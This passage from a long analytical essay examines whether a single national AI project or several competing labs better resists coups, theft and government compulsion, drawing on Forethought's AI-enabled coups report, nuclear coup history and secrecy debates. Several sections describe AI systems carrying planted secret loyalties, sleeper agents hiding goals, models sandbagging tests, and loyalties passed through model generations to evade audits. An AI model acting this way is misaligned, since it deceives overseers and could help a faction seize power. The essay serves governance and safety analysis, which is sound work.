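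The government would also have more reason to override a single dominant project. Suppose the harm to the government is 10 if it switches to a rival, 100 if it goes without frontier AI, and 40 if it forces a company to obey, because of lawsuits, delays and resignations. The government will then concede terms worth up to 10 to a company with rivals before switching, and up to 40 to a single project before using force. The single project has four times the bargaining power, but only it risks being seized. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why legal precedents matter. If a court ruling in the government's favour reduced the harm from compulsion to 5, the single project could win no more than one of several rivals could.

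The events of February fit this reasoning fairly well. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic, but the administration dropped that threat the same day OpenAI announced its deal. Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and most of its customers. It feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but Lin's early ruling limited the damage, and by May its annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion. The administration may also have backed away from the Defense Production Act because its lawyers doubted they could win, so the episode does not prove that rivals saved Anthropic from compulsion.

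The Mythos case is some evidence that a government listens more to a company that has something unique. Seven weeks after Trump said the government did not need Anthropic's technology, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaboration on the model. News reports around that time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Lin had already suspended the ban, which made this easier, and nothing in the court record suggests that the Pentagon accepted the two limits in return. The export controls in June, which took Anthropic's strongest models offline, show that a government can also respond to an exceptional model by tightening its control.

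Rivals can help a company that refuses a government demand, even while they take its contracts. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did trade associations whose members feared similar treatment. If the labs merged into one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to object or a reason to fear being next. However, the Cato Institute points out that blacklisting one company shows the others what might happen to them if they refuse, so having several labs does not guarantee that each will decide independently.

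Thayer's argument also gets stronger as the number of developers falls. A general who dislikes one company's terms can now use another's model, but a sole private supplier's terms would in effect be national policy written by unelected executives. Many people who want such a supplier to be free to refuse unlawful surveillance would not want it to decide which lawful wars the country could fight. Public ownership would remove that private veto. If officials then gave the project an improper order, any refusal would have to come from its own staff, the courts or Congress.

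## Takeover of a national project by a leader or faction

Refusals matter because nobody can yet take over a country alone. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders, officials have to keep the government running, and most of the public has to put up with the result. AI systems that could do enough of this work would let someone take power with far fewer accomplices, and a national project would own the best ones.

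### Why coups have needed so many people

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In a military coup, officers use troops, or the threat of them, to remove the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on his power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. He thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but less so against executive ones.

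The soldiers who carry out a military coup are often a minority. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explains how they can win. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most try to end up on the winning side. The plotters seize a radio station and a few important buildings, then announce that the army supports them. They may also call the generals together, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait for objections. If nobody objects, the claim starts to come true, because soldiers who preferred the old government go along with the new one when each thinks the others have changed sides.

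A takeover can succeed with very little real support. Suppose an officer would gain 1 by helping to defeat a coup, and lose 4 by opposing one that succeeds. He will resist only if he thinks the coup has less than a 20 percent chance of success. The plotters can therefore keep him from resisting by convincing him that their chance is higher than that, even if he doesn't support them and thinks they will probably fail.

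Coup leaders need people's cooperation after they take power. Davidson says that in Ghana, military rulers became so unpopular that they handed power back to a more democratic government.

Machines that could replace soldiers would change both stages. Davidson thinks a plotter would need the secret loyalty of only about 10 percent of a military's AI systems, if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Those other systems would already have instructions to stay out of it, so the plotter would not have to bluff them. If the public then went on strike, AI systems could keep offices and factories running, so a new ruler might not face the pressure that Ghana's officers did.

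Forethought is describing AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, along with robots that can do a soldier's job. Such capabilities were far beyond any existing system in April 2025, though many researchers thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. By December 2026, unreleased models had helped find the cryptographic weaknesses described earlier, but no army had replaced its soldiers with robots. A few people having sole use of a powerful hacking model is therefore a nearer danger than an obedient robot army.

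### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

The report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identifies three risk factors. One is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. Human officials can delay, resign or talk to journalists when they think an order is wrong, and AI replacements might do none of these things. Developers could train the replacements to put the law first, but the law may not settle who is in charge when two branches of government disagree. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country threatened by a rival power rushes to buy military robots. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without making clear which comes first.

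Davidson told AXRP that programming such robots simply to follow the president might be legal under current American law. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A leader might want obedient robots because he is tired of officials who obstruct his policies, and realize only later that the robots also make a coup possible.

The next risk factor is a secret loyalty, where an AI system has been trained to covertly serve one person or group. The system would do its normal work and pass its safety tests until that person or group told it to act. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they get a chance to pursue them. When Forethought published its report, planting a secret loyalty in a well-known model would have taken so much technical work that other staff would probably have noticed. If AI systems did the company's research,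 however, its chief executive could order them to plant one. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into the next generation, which could build it into the systems it designed for the armed forces. Inspectors who checked only the finished weapons might not catch a loyalty introduced several generations earlier.

The last is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. The number of leading projects could fall as costs rise. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The number of people with access inside each project could fall too. Many researchers now use the newest models because they need them for their work, but if AI did that work, perhaps only the project's leaders would still have access. They could ask for versions without safeguards or monitoring, citing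 productivity or national security, and staff would find it hard to refuse.

These dangers make one another worse. Research systems that openly obey a chief executive can plant secret loyalties to him in other models. Exclusive access to the best research models makes those loyalties harder for anyone else to detect. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities from outsiders, or give the leader's opponents slightly worse advice than it gives him.

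### From a lawful project to unlawful rule

Forethought describes an executive coup that begins with the kind of merger many people have proposed. The table follows that scenario and adds who could still intervene at each stage.

| Stage | What the head of state does | Who could still stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Puts all frontier AI under a new agency, citing national security | Legislators, who could refuse or set conditions |
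| Access | Keeps the best models for strategy, law and persuasion to himself | Project staff, auditors, and legislators who demand the same access |
| Elections | Uses the models to help his party win large majorities | Voters, journalists, and courts if he breaks election law |
| Enforcement | Has AI systems watch the public and pick out opponents to take to court | Judges, and officials who refuse or leak |
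| Emergency | Stages a crisis, blames a foreign power and takes emergency powers | Legislators and courts, if they can find out what happened |
| Rule | Dissolves the legislature and appoints a body of his own | Soldiers who refuse orders, protesters and strikers |

The merger may be legal, and some of the legislators who vote for it will have good reasons. By the time they have evidence of abuse, the president's party may hold most of the seats. The remaining defences increasingly depend on people AI could replace.

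Suppose five groups each have an independent 50 percent chance of stopping a president's coup. The coup then succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If AI systems replace three of the groups, such as officials, soldiers and workers who might strike, it succeeds 25 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how automation could make a coup much more likely to succeed even if the courts and legislature were no weaker than before.

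The election stage is among the most speculative. Forethought admits that nobody knows how much better than people AI will be at political strategy. Opposition parties would also have campaign advisers and AI models, so the president's advantage would depend on how much better his were. A two-month lead might not help him much. If the merged project was the only one with frontier models, and it gave nobody else access to them, the advantage could last through several elections.

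### Three possible usurpers

The head of government has the shortest route to taking over a national project. They already command the armed forces, and under a public project they might command the AI developers as well. If they can get openly obedient AI systems by asking for them, they don't need systems with secret loyalties. Their weakness is that many people are watching them, and they have to explain themselves in public while removing the checks on their power.

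A military or security faction would have weapons but no legal claim to govern, and probably no AI researchers of its own. In Forethought's example, the armed forces have several AI advisers, but most officers use the best one. A few senior officers with clearance for the strongest hacking tools use them to break into that adviser. They then have it tell everybody in the armed forces that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as the captured radio station in Singh's account, except that each officer would hear the message privately from an adviser they trusted.

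The project's leader would know the most about its AI systems but have the least authority to command troops, so he is the most likely to need AI systems with secret loyalties. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, Nathan Reeves runs Prometheus, an American project launched in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear what the Pentagon will do with his technology, so he has those systems build loyalty to him into every later model. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House. Vetting people for ambition or greed might not have excluded him, partly because he believes he is preventing something worse.

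Forethought expects the government to be more closely involved with a single merged project than with any one of several, because the president has limited time. Close supervision would make it harder for a project leader to plant a loyalty in the AI unnoticed, but it would also give the president more influence over the developers. A country worried mainly about chief executives might therefore welcome a public project, while one worried about its president should be more reluctant.

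### Whether several projects would be safer

Forethought's first argument against a single project is that it would be hard to audit. The project would know far more than anyone else about how to plant and find secret loyalties. Outsiders could not check its systems properly, and the project could not rely on its own checks if the models it used for them were already disloyal. Suppose an honest audit has a 30 percent chance of finding a secret loyalty, and a project builds five generations of models. If every generation gets an independent audit, the loyalty has a 17 percent chance of surviving all five. If only the first audit is honest, because the project runs the later ones with models that share the loyalty, that chance rises to 70 percent.

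Rival companies have the skill to do such audits but lack the access. Forethought wants auditors to see the inside of the model, its training data and, ideally, the code and its change history, and no company would willingly show all this to a competitor. A legislature could more easily order a public project to open its records to outside auditors, since the project would have no domestic competitors to hide them from. But the auditors would still need models about as good as the project's own, and would have to borrow them from the project they were checking. If there are several companies, an independent body can examine each one with tools supplied by the others.

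Governments and armies could also buy systems from several companies and have the systems monitor each other. This may help less than it seems, because Davidson estimates that 10 percent of the military's systems could be enough for a takeover. If an army bought its robots equally from four companies and one company's robots were secretly loyal to its chief executive, he would control 25 percent of them. The rest would protect the government only if they were willing to resist. Developers might have trained them to stay out of domestic politics, which is usually sensible but would be disastrous during a coup. However, robots that decide for themselves when to defend the constitution would also be dangerous.

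The suppliers would also need to be independent at every stage, including research. Forethought points out that if all the weapons makers used one AI project's models to design their products, that project could still compromise everything they made.

A single project would have no commercial reason to share its best models. Competition encourages companies to sell access, but they already keep some models to themselves for safety or security reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The main effect of competition is to limit how long one company can be alone at the frontier.

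The Mythos release made part of the coup debate less hypothetical, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws reduces the number of skilled people a plotter would have to recruit. Anthropic's limited release gave defenders time to fix their systems before attackers had similar tools, which should make a coup by hacking harder. But it also let one company's executives decide whose systems got this protection. If several companies have comparable models, an organisation that one of them turns down can try another. A government project could allocate the protection by public rules, but a president who was planning a coup could deny it to the legislature and the opposition parties.

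A public project could be easier to oversee in other ways. In April 2025, companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do. A legislature that paid for a national project could insist on regular reports, and its members could question the project's leaders under oath. These powers would be more useful against the project's leader than against a president whose party controlled the legislature, because the president's allies would be asking the questions.

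Forethought's remaining objection is that one project would be a single point of failure. If the government and the armed forces got all their AI from it, one secret loyalty or software flaw could affect every system they used. Several projects would limit the damage from each loyalty, but they would also have more leaders who might be tempted to attempt a takeover. If each leader has a 5 percent chance of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt across three projects is 14 percent. If an attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time when there are no rivals, a single project carries a 3 percent risk of a successful takeover. Three projects are safer only if the rivals bring the success rate below about 21 percent.

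Rivals may well be able to do that to a chief executive, but a president has authority over all of them. He could use the legal powers described earlier to commandeer every company, or give his contracts to whichever one was willing. Forethought accepts that senior officials could misuse their position even when several companies have similar models. In the 2026 dispute over Claude, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI announced a deal within hours. Against a determined president, having several companies would mostly provide delay and publicity, which are useful early in a takeover, while courts and voters can still act, but much less useful at the end.

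Companies could also collude, since three chief executives can reach a secret agreement more easily than three hundred people can. But each would have to trust the others to share power afterwards, and any of them could win public gratitude by exposing the plot. A more realistic danger than active conspiracy is that a company would notice something wrong with a rival's systems and say nothing, because both sold to the same government and it did not want to lose its own contracts.

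The benefit of having rivals might also disappear quickly. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead when AI begins to speed up its research tenfold. By the time the second company reaches the same point, the leader has made what would once have been 30 months of progress. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI becomes in effect a world government after a large enough acceleration. A country that relied on competition could then end up with a single dominant project anyway, run by a private company without the oversight that a planned merger might have included.

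Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers, such as racing or theft. They also think safeguards are worthwhile even though a determined leader could remove some of them. Many people who would take power if it were easy would never try to overcome several obstacles, and rules that benefit other powerful people are hard to abolish quietly.

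Some critics doubt that leaders would respond to the danger in this way. A president who came to fear an AI coup might put his own allies in charge of the labs, and his opponents would want to do the same when they took office. Others weigh the risk of a coup against the risk that AI systems themselves take control. If a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, a policy that cut the chance of a human takeover by 5 percentage points would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an AI takeover by more than half a point. Davidson answers that most of the safeguards he favours, such as audits for hidden goals and close monitoring of what AI systems do, would reduce both risks. Splitting AI development among competing projects is harder to defend this way, because those projects may have less time for safety work.

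### What kept nuclear weapons out of two coups

Nuclear weapons offer some evidence of what happens to a state's most dangerous asset during a struggle for control of the state. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, count nine countries that have built nuclear weapons and four that have had political crises serious enough to affect control of them. Nobody used a weapon without authority in any of these crises, though not always because the safeguards worked.

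During the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals took over Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. At Reggan, in the Sahara far to the south, a French team was preparing a plutonium device for a nuclear test. The team had recently postponed the test to 1 May because the device was not ready. When de Gaulle heard about the coup, he told the team to carry out the test early. One of the rebel generals, Maurice Challe, telephoned Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test, and reportedly asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. Thiry knew Challe well and gave him a vague answer.

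For about a day, nobody could be sure which side Thiry would take. Some of the soldiers at the site sympathised with the rebels, and the commander of French forces in the region had joined them. Civilian scientists urged Thiry to hurry. When it was time to move the core of the device to the test tower, a heavily guarded convoy drove off empty while an engineer took the core in his small Citroën. The team exploded the device at 6:05 on the morning of 25 April, about four hours after the generals had given up, and the explosion was much weaker than planned.

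Historians and security experts disagree about how dangerous this was. Brian Michael Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, once classed the story among things that never happened, but RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) describes a later book in which he takes it more seriously and discusses how the generals might conceivably have ended up with a nuclear device. Bruno Tertrais, who wrote the chapter on Algeria in Sokolski and Tertrais, thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show that he was still in charge. The generals had not planned their coup around the test and sent no troops to get the device. Even if they had taken it, they could not have used it as a weapon straight away, because its assembly mechanism was in the test tower, about 50 kilometres from the stores. In another chapter of the same volume, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan put more weight on the fact that Thiry seriously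 considered Challe's request before deciding against it.

Thirty years later, a group of senior Soviet officials got much closer to the top of a nuclear command system. To prevent the Soviet Union from breaking up, they cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday house on 18 August 1991. He could no longer use the portable console, or "nuclear suitcase", that let him authorise a launch, and he did not regain control of it for about 73 hours. Nikolai Sokov concludes in his chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais that this needed the cooperation of only three officials. The head of the KGB, the state security service, was responsible for Gorbachev's bodyguards and communications, and the defence minister and the chief of the general staff had the other two consoles.

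On 19 August the plotters raised the alert level of the country's nuclear forces. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk told Sokov that crews there received target information and had nuclear weapons on their aircraft for the first time he could remember. The base returned to a lower alert level after an hour.

According to Sokov, the plotters could have ordered a launch of those weapons if the early-warning system had detected an attack, but he does not know whether they could have done so without such a warning. Pauly and Sagan find it plausible that they could. Tertrais writes in the introduction that the heads of the three strategic services agreed to cut the plotters off from the launch system. Sokov is less reassured by the commanders' opposition. The head of the air force openly refused to support the coup, but his aircraft still went on alert because the order had come from above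 him.

The plotters in both coups tried to get some control over nuclear weapons and then set none off, but this is only weak evidence that plotters who controlled an AI project would leave it unused. Both coups collapsed within about three days, and the plotters had little use for a nuclear explosion. At most, the French generals might have used their bomb to bargain with Paris. A frontier AI system could help run ministries, watch the opposition and win elections, which a bomb cannot do, so anyone trying to take over a government would want it from the beginning.

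The physical barriers would be weaker too. The device at Reggan was in pieces, and the rebels would have had to send troops across the desert to get it. A model in daily use is already running, and the people most likely to misuse it may have an account. They would still need the data centre to keep working, which gives its operators some power to stop them. But the operators can use that power only if they know what is happening and have a way to switch it off.

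Locks that depend on more than one person could carry over better to an AI project. If a Soviet launch did require evidence of an attack, the plotters could not have removed that condition just by taking Gorbachev's console. An AI project could similarly require several officials to approve any change to a model's loyalties or safeguards, but this would work only if they did not all answer to the same person. After the coup, the Soviet government took the job of protecting its leaders away from the KGB, and a few months later Russia put government communications under another new agency. No single security chief could then both cut off the president's communications and control his bodyguards. But the military kept its two consoles, and nobody acted on a later proposal to give one to the prime minister.

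It is harder to replace Thiry, who had the authority to delay the test, knew who was asking him to do so, and had time to think about which side to take. An automated project might have nobody in his position. Its AI systems would act on whatever their developers had taught them about legitimate authority, and every copy would probably make the same choice. That could be safer than relying on one hesitant general if the developers had taught them well, but nobody further down would be able to decide differently.

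The Soviet Union had also tried the remedy that supporters of a single AI project recommend, which is to concentrate what needs guarding in fewer, more secure places. In January 1990, armed nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to capture nuclear weapons from Soviet bases. The army responded by removing weapons from almost all the outlying republics and putting most of them in a smaller number of better-guarded central stores. Record-keeping suffered in the rush and some stores became overcrowded, but the weapons were safer from crowds and rebels. The move didn't protect them from the plotters of August 1991, because one of the plotters was the defence minister, who was in charge of the guards.

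## How secrecy against thieves affects checks on insiders

An AI project's security could have the same weakness as that of the Soviet weapons stores, and fail to stop the people in charge from misusing the project. Most protection against theft works by keeping information from outsiders, including the legislators, auditors and journalists who might prevent that misuse.

### What five common measures do to a spy and to a leader

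Classification makes it a crime to pass on the project's secrets. That deters some would-be spies, though it did not deter Fuchs or Hall. It also deters an employee who wants to tell the public that the director is training models to serve him.

American intelligence staff can take urgent complaints to Congress, but the route runs partly through the officials they are complaining about. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, says that a complaint from May 2025 reached the eight senior legislators entitled to see it only in February 2026. The office of Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, then refused to show them the intelligence report behind it, citing executive privilege. The complaint accused Gabbard herself of wrongdoing. She called the claim that she had hidden it "a blatant lie", according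 to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. The public cannot judge who is right, because the evidence is secret. An AI project could well train and deploy a new model in the nine months this complaint took to reach the legislators.

Compartments limit what a spy in one team can learn. Forethought thinks they also make it much harder for an ordinary employee to plant a secret loyalty in the AI, because that employee would have to do it from inside a single team. But the leader can see into every compartment and may be the only person who can. If one group writes the training data and another runs the training, neither may realise that together they are planting a secret loyalty.

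Giving fewer people access removes both possible spies and possible witnesses. Suppose each person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a spy, as in the earlier example, and a 2 percent chance of reporting a serious abuse by the leader.

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy | Chance that someone reports the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 45% |

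The first cut, from 300 people to 100, removes most of the spy risk and weakens oversight only a little. The second cut reduces the risk by much less and weakens oversight much more. These figures are invented and based on the assumption that everyone with access can see the abuse. Dividing the work into compartments would prevent that.

Isolating the project from outside networks keeps remote hackers out and slows the theft of weights. It hardly affects a leader who works inside, unless the limits on outgoing data also apply to him. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders if somebody asks for help with a coup, but a model on an isolated network could not do that unless its builders had included a protected channel.

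Loyalty vetting looks for foreign ties, debts and secrets that a spy could exploit. A leader who wants power for himself may have none of these. If he also controls the vetting, he can use it to remove people who would refuse his orders. Vetting can also help a foreign rival. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of Qian Xuesen, an aerospace engineer whom the United States deported to China on unproven allegations of spying, and who went on to build China's missiles.

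### Security that binds the leader too

Some measures work against both thieves and insiders because they restrict what people can do, whatever they know. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat because they can demand permissions that a junior employee would never get, so it wants security rules to bind them too. Nobody, including the chief executive, could use a model that lacks safeguards except through an interface that records each request, or with several people's approval. Better still, the project might avoid training such models.

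Forethought also wants several people to review all the code that goes into a model. When training ends, the project would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters them, and store it in several safe places. Regular checks would reveal tampering by a spy or the director, but not a loyalty planted during training, because the fingerprint would match the disloyal model.

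Tamper-evident logs apply the same idea to the record of who did what. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can delete an order undetected if someone outside the project keeps a copy. Companies may resist because logs slow work down and a court could demand to see them. Researchers also routinely retrain models, and any researcher doing so could remove a model's safeguards. Forethought says this problem needs more research.

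Two-person approval stops a lone spy from copying the weights, but it stops a leader only if he cannot choose the second person. If each candidate has a 10 percent chance of approving an improper order, and he can replace anyone who refuses, he has a 65 percent chance of finding a willing one among ten. Forethought suggests that the legislature might have to approve appointments to the top posts and removals from them.

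A government could also make openness a condition of its help. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies might tell the government about the models they use internally in return for energy and stronger security. That would make it harder for a chief executive to misuse the models secretly, but it would do little to prevent misuse by a president, who would be receiving the reports.

### Who should have a dangerous capability

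Forethought compares the risk of a coup with the risk of proliferation, meaning that terrorists or hostile states get a dangerous capability. Its reasoning comes to roughly this:

| Who can use the capability | Coup risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|
| One person or small group | Very high | Low |
| A few trusted bodies | Much lower | Somewhat higher |
| Everyone | Low | High, if the capability is dangerous |
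| No one | Low, if nobody can get round the safeguards | Low, on the same condition |

The risk of a coup is worst when only one actor has a capability, because nobody else has the means to resist or even to recognise what is happening. Locking a capability away from everyone can lead to this situation, even though it looks like the safest option, because the first person to get round the restrictions becomes the only user. That person is quite likely to be a senior insider.

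Publishing everything would end exclusive access, and Forethought thinks most capabilities could be made public with negligible risk, but not those that would help someone design weapons. Several government bodies should oversee those, without sharing them widely. Hacking tools should go first to people who protect critical systems, and their use should be closely monitored, because a defender who finds a flaw could exploit it instead of fixing it. Employees and auditors should both have models that can do AI research, so that no small group can give an AI a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. AI that is good at political strategy should usually be available to everyone, and otherwise at least to all political parties.

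Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations roughly followed the advice on hacking tools. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the model as an example of the exclusive access that Forethought warned about. Sharing the model also created a security risk, since an unauthorised group gained access through an outside vendor.

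Giving a few trusted bodies access might strike about the right balance between the risk of a leak and the risk of a coup. Suppose each holder has a 2 percent chance of leaking the capability, a sole holder has a 5 percent chance of carrying out a successful coup, and each additional holder halves that chance. A second holder then adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of a leak but cuts the risk of a coup by 2.5 points. A fifth adds almost as much to the risk of a leak but cuts the risk of a coup by only 0.3 points. However, holders who all answer to the same president count as one.

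### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project had good reason to hide its budget from Germany, but its director, General Leslie Groves, also wanted to hide it from Congress. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that he feared legislators would cut off its funding or put the project's leaders through hostile investigations after the war.

The War Department first funded the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "expediting production". Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) wrote in a memo that officials had mentioned the project to a House subcommittee "in a general way" in secret sessions. By 1944 they needed more money. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how they asked congressional leaders for $800 million, about $12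 billion today, and for help hiding it. The leaders put the money under "expediting production" in a military spending bill. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for, and Edmondson found no questions about it in the floor debates.

Two members of Congress who did become suspicious made little progress. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating wasteful military spending, dropped his inquiry at the request of the secretary of war, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts. Representative Albert Engel paid for his own trips to look for waste at military sites. Officials repeatedly refused, without explanation, to let him into the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until President Roosevelt personally approved a visit.

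Even the members of Congress who knew about the Manhattan Project could do little more than agree to fund it. One of them, Senator Elmer Thomas, wrote that he had never heard of fission before officials briefed him, so he could hardly have judged whether the project was safe or well run. The project's counterintelligence officers could not easily have investigated Groves either, because they reported to him.

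*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that hiding the Manhattan Project from Americans may have drawn effort away from catching Soviet spies. Groves later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. Most of Congress therefore knew less about the bomb in the summer of 1945 than Soviet intelligence did.

Groves did have some reason to distrust Congress. The Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, caught one of the few informed members talking to a reporter who had apparently learned the secret, and had to persuade the reporter not to publish it. Nor did anyone use the project to seize power. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, taken from a short history by the Department of Energy, calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project's leaders make decisions without the usual political considerations. That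 freedom would be as useful to someone planning a coup as it was in wartime. The arrangement also outlasted the war, and Aftergood writes that the project set the pattern for later secret programmes, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

### Whether secret development is dangerous in itself

Daniel Kokotajlo argued against secrecy in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that AI companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expected them to stay quiet longer once AI could automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the newest systems were aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which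 warnings to take seriously.

Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up with misaligned AI that it believed to be aligned. If its members got alignment right, they would hold unprecedented power and have reasons to keep it, such as fear of prosecution for the risks they had taken. He also expects them to tell the president about the project early. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might close it, but one who was already helping to protect it from China would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

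Daniel Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he says that security experts at major labs tell him China has probably already got in.

As a compromise, he would keep the weights secret but have companies publish their best internal test results and their reasons for thinking their models are safe. Companies would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. The same few people would still make the decisions, but many more experts could point out their mistakes.

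The case for secrecy also has historical support. Situational Awareness quotes the physicist Edward Teller's account of urging Niels Bohr to keep fission results from the Nazis, and of Bohr insisting that secrecy must never enter physics. Yet on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. Groves allowed this partly because he expected much of the information to come out anyway and wanted to make clear what people could and could not discuss.

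The Soviet Union used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. Groves had guarded the most advanced technical details, while his critics thought even a general outline would save time for a rival. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin's judgement that the critics were more right than Groves, although Soviet spies also filled in what the report left out.

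Kokotajlo's plan would reveal less than the Smyth Report did, since a test score shows what a model can do but not how to build it. Published scores could still help a rival choose what to steal. In April 2026, Lohn thought China would have to steal Mythos even to learn what it could do. Publishing results might remove that motive for theft but make rivals want a capable model more. At the earlier rate of one spy in 5,000, a group of 10,000 researchers would include two spies on average. They could not copy the weights, but they could pass on what they learned or collect the model's answers for distillation. The plan is therefore safest where such leaks would do little harm.

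Knowing about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which the risk is greatest when competitors are hostile, close together in the race and aware of each other's progress. A commenter replied that a leader who knew nothing about its rivals could not tell that it was ahead. To be cautious, it would assume they were at least as far along, and so would put as little effort as it could into safety. Openness is therefore most useful when a project has a long lead, which is also when its leaders have the most to hide.

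### Whether one project makes the conflict worse

With several projects, some checks work even if no lab lets outsiders in. Developers with similar models have a fair idea of what their rivals' models can do. When Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the cryptographic weaknesses, either could have warned the government if the other had kept quiet. A merged project that found them alone could have kept them for its leader's use, and outsiders might never have known to ask about them. Forethought lists this among the drawbacks of a merger, because fewer organisations would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing.

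But each additional project is another place from which secrets can leak. If 300 people at each of three labs know much the same secrets, the chance that at least one is a spy is about 16 percent, compared with 6 percent for a single project with 300 people. Adding 30 independent inspectors to the single project would raise that chance only to 6.4 percent. The single project could therefore have a good deal of oversight and still leak less than the three labs.

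A single public project would also have fewer excuses for secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that sceptics of AI transparency cite trade secrets and business interests as well as national security. The first two would hardly apply to a project with no domestic competitors.

Inspectors can enter a project only with permission. If one of several labs shuts its auditors out, the others can still judge some of its claims, because they don't need its permission to build their own models. If a single project does so, everyone outside has to rely on what its leaders choose to disclose. A legislature could appoint the inspectors itself and write their access into law, but a president who controlled the project's security could still cancel their clearances and claim to be protecting the country from spies.

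## Arrangements between one project and many

A single project can shut out its inspectors, while several labs give thieves more targets. Many recent proposals fall between these two arrangements. They differ mainly in where copies of the weights would be kept and who could overrule whom.

| Design | Who could still steal the weights | Who could still seize or capture it | If someone breaks the rules |
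|---|---|---|---|
| One project that only trains models | Spies in the project or in any company with a copy | The government or the project's leaders | Companies keep their old models but cannot train new ones |
| A few labs under one security standard | Anyone able to rob the least secure lab | The government, or whoever captures the regulator | The regulator stops one lab and the others carry on |
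| An international project | Spies in any member state | The state that hosts the machines | Partners withhold keys and chips |
| A national project with safeguards | Insiders and top intelligence services | The head of government | Courts, legislators and staff have to step in |

### A project that only trains models

Forethought suggests confining a central project to safety testing and pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. A fuller version would have more than five such companies and bar the project from selling services or spending money on lobbying. Western developers would no longer race each other to do bigger training runs, because only the central project could do pre-training.

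In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) describes a similar division of work between countries. A central project would train the model, and licensed companies or agencies in each member country could adapt it. Monitors would check that they did not copy the model or give it dangerous abilities. Belfield compares the arrangement to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies power stations.

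The security of this design depends on how the project shares its models. If companies adapt the models on the project's own machines, the weights stay in one place, but the project can cut off any company. If each company gets a copy, it can keep working during a dispute with the project, but thieves have more targets. With a 5 percent risk of theft at the project and 10 percent at each of five companies, the chance of at least one theft is 44 percent. But the companies' copies would be less valuable than the project's best model, so a thief would gain less from most of these thefts.

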